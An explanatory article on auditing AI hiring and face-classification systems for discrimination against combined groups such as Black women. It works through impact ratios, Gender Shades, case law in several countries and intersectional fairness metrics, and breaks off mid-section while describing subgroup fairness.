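# Auditing AI Systems for Discrimination on Combined Protected Characteristics

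## Why checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination

A discrimination audit of an AI system checks whether the system's decisions or mistakes harm some groups of people more than others. Employers, lenders, regulators and outside researchers carry out these audits, usually by sorting the people the system has judged into groups and comparing some rate across the groups. The groups are based on protected characteristics, which are attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. In the United States, the list of protected characteristics varies by statute. According to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, color, religion, sex, national origin and (by later amendment) pregnancy. The Americans with Disabilities Act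 covers disability, and the statute on credit also covers age, marital status and receipt of public assistance.

Auditors mostly check protected characteristics one at a time. They compare women with men, then Black people with white people, and if the rates are close both times, they report no disparity. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) observe that recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations. Such audits can miss a system that treats Black women badly but treats women in general and Black people in general well enough. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality in 1989. Women and Black people are each single-characteristic groups, and Black women are an intersectional group.

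### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The nearest terms in UK and EU law are direct and indirect discrimination. An employer who sets a résumé screener to mark down women commits disparate treatment. An employer who sets it to mark down long employment gaps, without considering sex, may still face a disparate impact claim if women have more such gaps and the gaps predict little about who can do the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),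 the agency that enforces US federal laws against workplace discrimination.

Audit figures are most directly relevant to disparate impact law, because it concerns results and requires no proof of motive. In hiring, the basic figure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued by the EEOC (1978) and other federal agencies, set a threshold for this ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement officials generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, which the Guidelines call "adverse impact".

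The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives an example in which an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. This is below the four-fifths threshold, and the employer would usually have to justify the procedure. The agencies called the threshold a "rule of thumb", not a legal definition. Smaller gaps can still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not count if the numbers are small. The Guidelines apply to race, sex and ethnic groups, while other laws cover age and disability.

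The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, and in July the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review; no final rule seems to have followed by early December. The agency had already taken down its 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth. None of this repeals the statute, and *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis in the Daily Report, points out that disparate impact liability will outlast the Guidelines. The four-fifths rule is still the first measure most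 people in the field use.

### An invented hiring tool

In an invented example, a hiring tool screens 10,000 applicants and selects some for interviews.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Compared with | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 8,000 | 2,480 | 31.0% | – | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 2,000 | 552 | 27.6% | White applicants | 0.89 |
| Men | 5,200 | 1,608 | 30.9% | – | 1.00 |
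| Women | 4,800 | 1,424 | 29.7% | Men | 0.96 |
| White men | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% | Black men | 0.88 |
| White women | 4,000 | 1,280 | 32% | Black men | 0.94 |
| Black men | 1,200 | 408 | 34% | – | 1.00 |
| Black women | 800 | 144 | 18% | Black men | 0.53 |

An auditor who stops after the first four rows finds impact ratios of 0.89 by race and 0.96 by sex, both well above the 0.8 threshold. The last four rows, which cover the same decisions, show a ratio of 0.53 for Black women. The tool selected 144 of the 800 Black women, but would have selected 272 at the rate for Black men.

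The low rate disappears from the upper rows because a single-characteristic rate is a weighted average of the rates inside it. Black men are 60% of the Black applicants and Black women 40%, so the rate for Black applicants is

$$0.6 \times 34\% + 0.4 \times 18\% = 27.6\%.$$

In the comparison by race, the high rate for Black men offsets the low rate for Black women. In the comparison by sex, their low rate is hidden mostly because only one in six of the women is Black, and the rest are white women with a rate of 32%.

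The dilution can be severe. If the tool had rejected all 800 Black women and every other outcome had stayed the same, women's selection rate would be 1,280 out of 4,800, or 26.7%, compared with 30.9% for men. The impact ratio by sex would be 0.86, which still passes. The comparison by race would fail, but only once the selection rate for Black women fell below 11%.

The figures also help distinguish additive from intersectional discrimination. Additive discrimination is the sum of separate disadvantages on two or more grounds, with no extra effect from the combination. Intersectional discrimination is disadvantage that arises from the combination itself. In this example, the separate effects are, if anything, advantages, since the rate for white women is 2 points above that for white men, and the rate for Black men is 4 points above it. Adding both effects to the 30% rate for white men gives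 an expected rate of 36% for Black women, but their actual rate is 18%. This 18-point shortfall is the interaction effect, the part of the group's outcome that the separate effects don't explain, and it is the statistical pattern one would expect from intersectional discrimination.

A ratio of 0.53 is a reason to ask the employer to justify the tool, but it does not prove discrimination. The 800 Black women might differ from the other applicants in experience or training, and the employer might be able to show that what the tool measures matters for the job.

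The agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule considered combined groups and decided that employers need not compare them. In the 1979 answers, the EEOC and its partners reasoned that neutral and objective procedures with no adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group "are unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup", such as Black women. Employers still had to keep records, and the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. The agencies' reasoning may have been a fair guess about the paper tests and height requirements of the 1970s, but it does not hold mathematically, because passing separate checks on race and sex only very loosely limits how a procedure can affect a combined group.

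### The extreme case

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest example of how loose those limits are. In a population split evenly by race and by sex, with race and sex independent, a classifier (a system that sorts cases into yes and no) accepts all the Black men and white women and no one else.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
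| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so both impact ratios are a perfect 1.0. Yet the classifier accepts every Black man and white woman and rejects every Black woman and white man. Comparing rates on one characteristic at a time cannot reveal this, however large the sample or strict the threshold. Kearns and colleagues call the pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favor a party. They stress that it can arise unintentionally, and they found similar violations in the output of standard machine learning methods on real datasets.

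Switching to a different measure does not solve this problem. Selection rates ignore whether each decision was right, so many auditors prefer measures that account for errors, such as the false positive rate. Among people who lack the quality a system is looking for, this is the share it marks as having it. In hiring, that means the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects. A false positive from a fraud detector puts an innocent person under suspicion, but one from a hiring tool gives an unsuitable applicant an interview. The harm in hiring comes from false negatives, the suitable applicants whom the tool rejects. In the two-by-two example, if suitability is unrelated to race and sex, the false positive rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people alike, but 100% for Black men and zero for Black women.

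A score is calibrated if each value matches the fraction of people with that score who turn out to have the predicted outcome. For example, of a hundred applicants who score 0.7, about seventy should do well in the job. Calibration too can hold on each characteristic and fail on the combination. Suppose equal numbers of applicants from the four groups score 0.7, and 80% of the Black women and white men among them would do well, compared with 60% of the Black men and white women. Every single-characteristic group then averages 70%, as the score predicts, but the score understates Black women's success rate by ten percentage points.

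### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) brought the issue to wide notice. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing test collections were of little use because they included few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the 500 people in one US government benchmark. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into darker and lighter halves. The products' error rates were as follows.

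| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker faces | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter faces | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Unlike the invented hiring tool, these products would have failed the single-characteristic comparisons, since all three did worse on women than on men and worse on darker faces than on lighter ones. But an auditor with only those comparisons would have misjudged which people the errors affected. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces, and nearly all of those errors were on darker women. Darker men were the group it classified best, which the overall rate for darker faces would have hidden. The separate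 gaps also don't add up to the combined one. Microsoft's error rate was 0% for lighter men, 1.7% for lighter women and 6.0% for darker men. Adding the gaps would predict 7.7% for darker women, but the actual rate was 20.8%.

Picture quality was another possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. The pattern persisted, and every error Microsoft's product made on the South African faces was on a darker woman.

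*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019), a follow-up with data from August 2018, found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Errors on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not named did far worse. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of the darker women and the product from Kairos, a smaller vendor, misclassified 22.50%, although their overall error rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%. Public naming probably helped, but these results don't prove that it made the difference. The first study had no figures for Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can say how much either had changed in the meantime, and the re-test used the same portraits, which the named companies had had the chance to study.

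### What the arithmetic leaves open

Finding the 18% figure in the hiring example took one extra table. Interpreting it is harder because it requires answering three questions.

Someone has to decide whether Black women have a complaint of their own when neither women nor Black people in general have one, and whom to compare them with. Their ratio is 0.53 compared with Black men and 0.60 compared with white men. There must also be some limit on which groups count. Kearns and colleagues point out that if an auditor may define a group after seeing the results, any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the people it misclassifies.

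The hypothetical employer has 800 Black women among its applicants and knows every applicant's race and sex. If only eight Black women had applied, a selection rate near 18% would mean one or two were selected, which could easily be due to luck. Adding characteristics creates more groups with fewer people in each. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can combine in 1,024 ways, so 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten per combination. An auditor who tests every combination will find some alarming ratios by chance.

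For a gap to count as legal proof of discrimination, a court or regulator must first be willing to consider the combined group, and then accept that the gap is large and certain enough to make the employer answer for it.

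## How the law treats discrimination on combined grounds

Anti-discrimination statutes usually list protected characteristics one by one and leave open how to treat a complaint that depends on two of them together. Courts have had to decide, and they have disagreed for fifty years. Whether Black women in the hiring example could sue over their 18% selection rate depends on the country, on whether they allege disparate treatment or disparate impact and, in the United States, partly on which court hears the case.

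Lawyers commonly sort cases with more than one ground into sequential, additive and intersectional discrimination. Sequential discrimination happens on different grounds on different occasions, as when a manager denies a Black woman a promotion in March because of her sex and a training place in June because of her race. Additive discrimination can happen in a single decision, as when an employer takes five points off every woman's score and five off every Black applicant's, so that Black women lose ten. Ordinary law can deal with both because the claimant can prove each ground alone. In an intersectional case, the claimant may be unable to prove either ground alone, as when an employer discriminates against Black women but treats white women and Black men well.

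### DeGraffenreid and Crenshaw's critique

Five Black women brought the best-known case about discrimination on combined grounds, DeGraffenreid v. General Motors. The company had hired no Black women at its St. Louis plant before 1964. During the recession of the early 1970s, it laid off workers on a "last hired, first fired" basis, and all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule, though neutral on its face, continued the effects of the earlier exclusion.

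A federal district court in Missouri rejected the argument in 1976. General Motors had been hiring women, all of them white, for years before 1964, so the court saw no past sex discrimination for the rule to carry forward. It suggested that the plaintiffs pursue their race claim by joining a separate race case already pending against the company. They could sue for race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not for a combination of the two, because the judge thought a combined claim would give them a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended.

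The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case next, relied mainly on a new Supreme Court ruling that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems. In its 1977 decision, it declined to endorse all of the district court's reasoning on race and sex. *Lam's Legacy*, a California Law Review note on how courts handle claims of discrimination on combined grounds, presents the Eighth Circuit as agreeing with the district court more firmly than the decision supports.

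Crenshaw's 1989 article on intersectionality drew partly on this case. Crenshaw argued that courts used a "single-axis framework" that took white women as the model victims of sex discrimination and Black men as the model victims of race discrimination, so a Black woman could win only to the extent that her experience matched that of one of these groups. In another of Crenshaw's examples, Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, the Ninth Circuit refused to let a Black woman represent all female employees in a class action because she claimed discrimination as a Black woman. The Ninth Circuit thus treated Black women as too different from other women to represent them, although the court in the first case had treated them as too similar to have a claim of their own. The ruling also confined Moore to statistics on Black women, and there were too few of them in the relevant jobs to prove much.

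Crenshaw argued that the disadvantage Black women face is sometimes specific to them, but can also resemble white women's or Black men's, or combine the two. The article compares this to an accident at a crossroads, where the injury may be caused by a car from any direction or by several cars from different directions at once. The single-axis approach is like refusing to help the injured person until someone has established which road the car was on.

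### Recognition in the United States

Federal appeals courts began to accept combined claims in 1980, a year after the EEOC and its partner agencies had told employers that they need not compare subgroups such as Black women. In Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association, a Black woman had applied for a promotion that went to a Black man, and the trial court took his race as proof that race had played no part. The Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. It reasoned that Title VII forbids discrimination because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and that the "or" covers any or all of the items on the list.

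To fit the claim into existing law, the court in Jefferies used the "sex-plus" theory, under which an employer can discriminate by sex against only those women who have an additional characteristic, which in Jefferies was race. The theory goes back to Phillips v. Martin Marietta, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that refused to hire mothers of preschool children but hired fathers of preschool children. Most of the people the company hired for the job were women, but it could still be discriminating by sex against women with preschool children.

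The theory allowed courts to hear Black women's claims, but it makes sex the main ground and race a qualifier. *Lam's Legacy* criticizes this for treating women of color as a subdivision of a supposedly neutral category of women. The theory also determines the comparator, the person or group whose treatment the court compares with the claimant's. A sex-plus claimant must have been treated worse than people of the opposite sex who share the "plus", so a Black woman must have been treated worse than Black men. Jefferies also left open whether Black women suffer more of the discrimination that Black men and white women suffer or a different kind, a question *Lam's Legacy* takes from the legal scholar Kathryn Abrams.

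In Hicks v. Gates Rubber Co. (1987), the Tenth Circuit allowed a Black woman who worked as a security guard to combine evidence of racial hostility with evidence of sexual harassment to show that her workplace as a whole was hostile. In *Beyond checkboxes*, a guide for lawyers who represent employees, Meyers (2025) treats the case as setting a general rule against splitting such claims into parts. But the decision was about harassment evidence and is not an obvious precedent for statistics on selection rates.

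The Ninth Circuit went furthest, in Lam v. University of Hawaiʻi (1994). Maivân Clech Lâm, a Vietnamese woman, had applied in 1987 to direct a program in Pacific and Asian legal studies. She presented testimony that the chair of the appointments committee had called her "brusque" and objected to her disagreeing in print with a white male colleague. Another professor had said that the director should not be a woman, assuming that Japanese nationals would not work with one. Lâm made the first shortlist, but the law school abandoned that search. In a second search, the committee offered the post to a white woman, who declined. The trial court dismissed the case without a trial. It reasoned that the committee could not have been biased against Asians or against women because it had looked favorably on an Asian man and a white woman.

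The appeals court found this reasoning absurd as well as unfair. By the same logic, an employer that refused to hire white men could defend itself by pointing to the Asian men and white women it had hired. The judges criticized the trial court for giving racism and sexism an "almost mathematical treatment". They seem to have objected to the assumption that the effects of race and sex simply add up, rather than to mathematics itself. The interaction effect, which is 18 percentage points in the hiring example, measures what the trial court ignored.

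*Lam* has had less influence than its language suggests. *Lam's Legacy* finds that lower courts within the Ninth Circuit have developed the idea very little in thirty years and have often ignored it. It also reports that workers who allege intersectional discrimination lose 96% of their cases, compared with 73% for workers who allege a single ground. Legal doctrine probably explains only part of that gap. Some people plead several grounds because they have strong evidence on none of them, and they would lose under any rule.

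Jefferies, Hicks and Lam were mainly about how employers had treated one person. An audit usually produces statistics about a group, so the more relevant precedent is Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming, which the Tenth Circuit decided in 2020. Affinity had taken over a casino in Colorado and laid off many of its staff. Former employees over forty sued, and the women among them alleged that the layoffs had fallen hardest on women over forty. Title VII does not cover age, but the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to accept a Title VII claim for sex discrimination with age as the "plus".

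The judges relied on Bostock v. Clayton County, a Supreme Court decision issued a few weeks earlier. Under Bostock, sex is a cause of a firing if the employer would have kept the same person if they had been of the other sex, even if there were other causes. A woman over forty who would have kept her job as a man over forty therefore has a sex discrimination claim, however well the employer treated younger women. The court revived the disparate impact claim, which rested on figures for who had lost their jobs. It upheld the dismissal of the sex-plus-age disparate treatment claim because the complaint contained too little to suggest that Affinity had deliberately singled out older women. The ruling only decided whether the case could proceed, and the plaintiffs had not yet proved anything. Still, in the six western states of the Tenth Circuit, figures on a combined group can support a disparate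 impact claim under Title VII. The reasoning seems to apply equally to sex plus race.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether Title VII allows intersectional claims. The EEOC had accepted them by 2006, when its compliance manual on race discrimination treated Black women as protected even if an employer discriminated against neither white women nor Black men. However, federal agencies have since pulled back from disparate impact in general.

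California's Senate Bill 1137, in force since January 1, 2025, extends the state's civil rights laws to any combination of protected characteristics. Meyers describes California as the first state to recognize intersectional discrimination in this way. The law does not limit claims to two grounds or require one ground to be primary. California employment law also covers disparate impact, so a court there would probably have to consider the hiring tool's 18% rate for Black women. Meyers advises lawyers to demand employers' records broken down by combinations such as race and sex or age and disability, which is roughly what an intersectional audit contains.

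### The British provision that never took effect

British courts reached something like the single-axis position in Bahl v. Law Society. Kamlesh Bahl, an Asian woman who had been vice-president of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, won claims of race and sex discrimination at an employment tribunal. The tribunal had compared her with a white man without separating the two grounds. In 2004 the Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake, because the tribunal needed evidence to support a finding on each ground separately.

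Parliament responded with *Equality Act 2010, Section 14*, on "combined discrimination". Under this section, an employer would discriminate by treating someone less favorably because of a combination of two characteristics than it would treat a person who has neither. The claimant would not have to prove direct discrimination on either characteristic separately, which would remove the obstacle in Bahl.

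The section also limits a combined claim to two characteristics, so an older disabled Black woman would have to leave out at least two of hers. The Act protects nine characteristics, but only seven can be combined: age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership, are excluded. An employer also keeps its defenses on each characteristic. For example, if it may lawfully reserve a counseling job for women, a Black man it rejects for being a man cannot avoid that exception by claiming discrimination on race and sex together.

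The most important restriction for AI auditors is that section 14 covers only direct discrimination, which is roughly equivalent to disparate treatment. If the invented hiring tool used employment gaps, postcodes and job titles but not race or sex, its effect on Black women would normally fall under indirect discrimination law rather than section 14.

Some British authority supports claims of combined indirect discrimination, although it predates the Equality Act. Tilern DeBique, a soldier from St Vincent and a single mother, had to be available for duty at all times. Immigration rules prevented her from bringing over a half-sister to look after her child. A British single mother could have had a relative to stay, and soldiers without sole care of a child did not need one. In 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding of indirect discrimination, accepting that the two rules together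 disadvantaged her as a woman of her national origin.

Section 14 has never come into force. The government of the day shelved it in 2011, citing the cost to business. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to strengthen protection against "dual discrimination", and the UK government's *Equality law call for evidence*, which ran from April to June 2025, appeared to be a first step. In the accompanying document, the government said it was considering how to bring section 14 into force and asked for evidence about what the section leaves out, including indirect discrimination and combinations involving pregnancy.

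The plan then stalled. In *Discrimination*, a written answer to Parliament in November 2025, the equalities minister promised only to confirm next steps "in due course" (Bailey, 2025). In March 2026 ministers published sample clauses on pay gap reporting instead of the draft equality bill they had been promising, according to *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (Full Fact, 2026) found in May that no bill had reached Parliament, and the legislative program published the next day in *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) did not include one. On October 29, 2026 the UK government announced that it intends to produce guidance on how existing law protects against combined discrimination. The published summary of its response commits to bringing a different dormant part of the Act, on socio-economic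 disadvantage, into force, but makes no such commitment for section 14.

### The European Union after Parris

The EU's Court of Justice considered combined grounds in Parris v. Trinity College Dublin (2016). David Parris, a lecturer, wanted his male partner of more than thirty years to receive a survivor's pension. The college's scheme paid one only if the employee had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, and Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until 2011, so neither he nor any other gay employee born before 1951 could have met the condition. Younger gay employees still had time to register a partnership, and straight employees of Parris's age had always been able to marry.

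The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation, because EU law left member states to decide whether to recognize same-sex partnerships and from what date. It found none by age either, because the relevant directive lets pension schemes set age conditions. The judges also held that discrimination may rest on several grounds, but that combining them creates no new category of discrimination. A claimant who cannot establish discrimination on either ground alone therefore cannot establish it on the two combined. Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser in the case, had urged the judges to consider the two factors together.

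After the ruling, EU law can handle additive discrimination but is poorly equipped for intersectional discrimination. A claimant may still allege indirect discrimination, but must argue each ground separately. Protection also varies by ground. EU law forbids race discrimination in employment, education, housing and services, and sex discrimination in employment and services, but its directives on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover little beyond work. If a credit-scoring model disadvantages someone as an older woman, she can therefore rely on EU law for sex discrimination but not for age discrimination, though national law may add protection.

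The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 makes an exception for pay. It defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on a combination of sex and any other ground or grounds that the EU's race and employment directives protect. Because "grounds" is plural, a claim could combine sex with both ethnic origin and disability, but it must include sex. Under the preamble, national courts should take the combination into account when they choose a comparator and set compensation, and a claimant without a real comparator may rely on a hypothetical comparator or on statistics. Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive gives employers no additional duty to collect data on any characteristic except sex, so most employers' data will not reveal intersectional pay discrimination.

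Raphaële Xenidis, a scholar of EU equality law, argued in 2020 that predictive systems will make the single-ground approach harder to sustain. A prejudiced manager may think in broad categories, such as women or foreigners. A predictive model sorts people by many variables at once and can pick out much narrower groups, whose boundaries need not follow any one legal ground. For example, a hiring model might give low scores to applicants who have both a career break and a degree from one of a few colleges. If Black women are the only group in which both features are common, the model disadvantages Black women and hardly anyone else, even if its builders never thought about race or sex. Xenidis expects intersectional discrimination to be typical of such systems and looks for ways to reinterpret the existing directives to cover it.

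Parris may be less of a barrier than it appears. In 2021 the same court considered a Polish hospital that paid an allowance to some workers with disabilities but not others, depending on when they had handed in a certificate. The hospital argued in effect that it could not be discriminating by disability, since everyone concerned was disabled. The court held that treating some members of a protected group worse than other members of the same group can be discrimination. Although the case concerned only one ground, it undermines the idea that an employer who treats Black men well cannot have discriminated by race against Black women.

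### Human rights law, South Africa and Canada

The Council of Europe, a separate body with 46 member states, has more flexible law. The European Convention on Human Rights ends its list of grounds with "other status", so its court in Strasbourg need not fit every complaint under a named ground. In B.S. v. Spain (2012), the court faulted Spanish judges for ignoring the particular vulnerability of an African woman working as a prostitute who had complained of police abuse. In a 2017 case against Portugal, it found discrimination on the grounds of sex and age together, after judges had cut a woman's damages for a botched operation partly because they assumed that sexual activity mattered less to a fifty-year-old mother. The court did not set out a test for combined grounds in either case. A 2023 study for the Council by Ivana Bartoletti and Xenidis counts intersectional discrimination among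 the harms from AI that European equality law is not well prepared to address.

South Africa's constitution forbids unfair discrimination "directly or indirectly" on "one or more grounds", and its Constitutional Court has applied this to combined grounds. Maria Mahlangu, a domestic worker with poor eyesight, drowned in her employer's swimming pool in 2012. Her daughter could not claim compensation, because the law on workplace injuries excluded domestic workers in private homes. In Mahlangu v. Minister of Labour (2020) the court struck down the exclusion. The judges compared domestic workers with the employees whom the law protected, and observed that domestic workers were overwhelmingly Black women. Although the exclusion did not mention race or sex, they found that it discriminated indirectly on the intersecting grounds of race, sex and gender. They explicitly adopted intersectionality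 as a method, and considered the exclusion in light of the history of apartheid, which had pushed Black women into domestic work.

The reasoning in Mahlangu is close to what an auditor of a neutral algorithm would want from a court. The court found that a rule naming no protected characteristic discriminated through its effect on a combined group, without requiring proof of discrimination based on race alone or sex alone. However, the exclusion covered an entire occupation and its effect was obvious without any statistical test, whereas the effects of a hiring model are partial and usually disputed.

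The Canadian Human Rights Act, a federal statute, has included the same principle since 1998. It covers practices based on one or more grounds "or on the effect of a combination of prohibited grounds". The word "effect" extends the provision to disparate impact, and the Act sets no maximum number of grounds.

### Whom to compare

In the hiring example, four comparators are plausible for Black women. Their own selection rate is 18% throughout.

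| Comparator | Comparator's selection rate | Ratio for Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 34.0% | 0.53 |
| White women | 32.0% | 0.56 |
| All other applicants | 31.4% | 0.57 |
| White men | 30.0% | 0.60 |

All four ratios are far below 0.8, so the choice of comparison group hardly matters here. It matters a great deal in the extreme case from Kearns and colleagues, in which a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Black women have an overwhelming case when compared with either accepted group. Section 14, although written for intersectional discrimination, would miss this case because it would compare Black women with white men, who share neither characteristic and are also all rejected.

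This has led to a respectable argument that the law needs no separate category for combined claims. A court testing for race discrimination should hold everything else constant, including sex. It would then compare Black women with white women, find 18% against 32%, and have a case based on race alone. British law already requires that a comparator's circumstances not differ materially from the claimant's, and guidance on existing law could build on that.

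The argument is fairly strong for direct discrimination, and if the trial court in Lam had followed it, the court would have had to let the case go forward. It is weaker for indirect discrimination. The main British test is whether a practice disadvantages people who share the claimant's characteristic. If the characteristic is race, the natural group is all Black applicants, whose rate of 27.6% is not far below the 31% for white applicants. A tribunal could restrict the comparison to women, but the wording of the test does not suggest that it should.

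Comparators are also harder to find among real employees than in a dataset. A firm may employ one Asian woman and no Asian men at her level. Meyers advises lawyers to argue that the lack of a perfect comparator should not defeat a claim, and to show how the employer treated people who share some of the client's characteristics. In Withler v. Canada (2011), Canada's Supreme Court similarly warned that looking for an exactly matching group can hide discrimination that arises from several factors at once.

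The main differences between the systems are these.

| Law | Comparator | Covers disparate impact? | Grounds that may combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sex-plus (Frappied) | People of the opposite sex who share the "plus" | Yes, in the Tenth Circuit | Sex and at least one more |
| US, Lam | None fixed | Not decided | No stated limit |
| California, SB 1137 | None fixed | Apparently yes | Any number |
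| UK, section 14 (not in force) | Someone with neither characteristic | No | Two of seven |
| EU directives after Parris | Someone who differs on the single ground | Yes, one ground at a time | None, unless a ground succeeds alone |
| EU Pay Transparency Directive | Real or hypothetical; statistics allowed | Yes, for pay | Sex and one or more others |
| South Africa | None fixed | Yes | Any number |
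| Canada (federal) | No exact match needed | Yes | Any number |

### The worry about endless subclasses

The judge in DeGraffenreid feared that new protected classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" and open a Pandora's box. Ten years later, in Judge v. Marsh, a federal court in Washington, D.C. warned that combined claims could turn discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra". It accepted Jefferies but allowed claimants to combine only two grounds. Section 14 has the same limit.

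The number of possible combinations is less alarming than the language used to describe it. Title VII's five grounds can combine in 26 ways, counting every set of two or more, and the seven characteristics in section 14 make 21 pairs. Each ground contains several groups, so the number of distinct groups of people is much larger, but a court only has to consider the claimant's combination, and the claimant has to prove that this combination made the difference. Someone who pleads five characteristics gains nothing unless the evidence supports all five, and each added characteristic usually makes evidence harder to find. The limit of two also has no basis in Title VII's wording if "or" in the list of grounds means "any or all", as the Fifth Circuit held.

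This reply is convincing for disparate treatment, where the claimant must show that the employer acted because of the combination, but weaker for disparate impact. An employer can avoid deliberately mistreating any group, however many there are, but it cannot ensure that a neutral test yields similar selection rates for every possible combination of race, sex, age, religion and disability. Some small groups will do badly by chance, and a lawyer with the full data could find one and then look for a client who belongs to it. Courts in the more open systems have mostly dealt with groups that were easy to identify before anyone looked at the numbers, such as South Africa's domestic workers. They have said little so far about groups found by searching an algorithm's results.

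## What the metrics measure, and whether it is what the law means

A court that accepts Black women as a group still needs a measure of how badly the hiring tool treated them, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Most of these measures are parity metrics, which compare how often different groups receive an outcome. They can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions. The hiring tool fails the four-fifths rule badly but passes another well-known metric with a tolerance that sounds strict.

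### Scoring the hiring tool

The simplest metric is the worst impact ratio, which is the lowest ratio of any group. For the hiring tool, it is 0.53, the ratio for Black women. Some researchers subtract this ratio from one and call the result, here 0.47, demographic disparity. Both figures depend on only two groups. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) criticizes the metric for giving no detail about the other groups. If the tool had selected 20% of white women instead of 32%, 480 fewer white women would have got an interview, but the ratio would still be 0.53.

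James Foulds and colleagues, in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), extended the four-fifths rule to combined groups under the name differential fairness. They replaced the fixed threshold with a sliding scale, ε, modeled on a standard measure of data privacy. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome *y* and every pair of groups *i* and *j*,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(y \mid \text{group } i)}{P(y \mid \text{group } j)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

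An ε of zero means identical rates, and an impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. For the hiring tool, ε is ln(0.34/0.18), or about 0.64.

For selections alone, this is the worst impact ratio on a logarithmic scale. But the definition also covers rejections, which matter when selection rates are high. If a tool accepted 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.92, which would raise little concern. The rejection rates would be 2% and 10%, a fivefold difference, so ε would be 1.6.

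If ε is low for combined groups, it is at least as low for each characteristic separately, as *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) notes, because averages of the groups' rates can't lie further apart than the highest and lowest rates. However, ε can be low for each characteristic and still high for combined groups. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that differential fairness protects every group regardless of size. But if the tool rejects all three members of a tiny group, ε is infinite, so practical versions smooth the rates of small groups.

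Kearns and colleagues took a different approach with subgroup fairness. They multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the result to stay within a tolerance γ for every group:

$$P(\text{group}) \times \left|\,\text{overall rate} - \text{group's rate}\,\right| \le \gamma.$$

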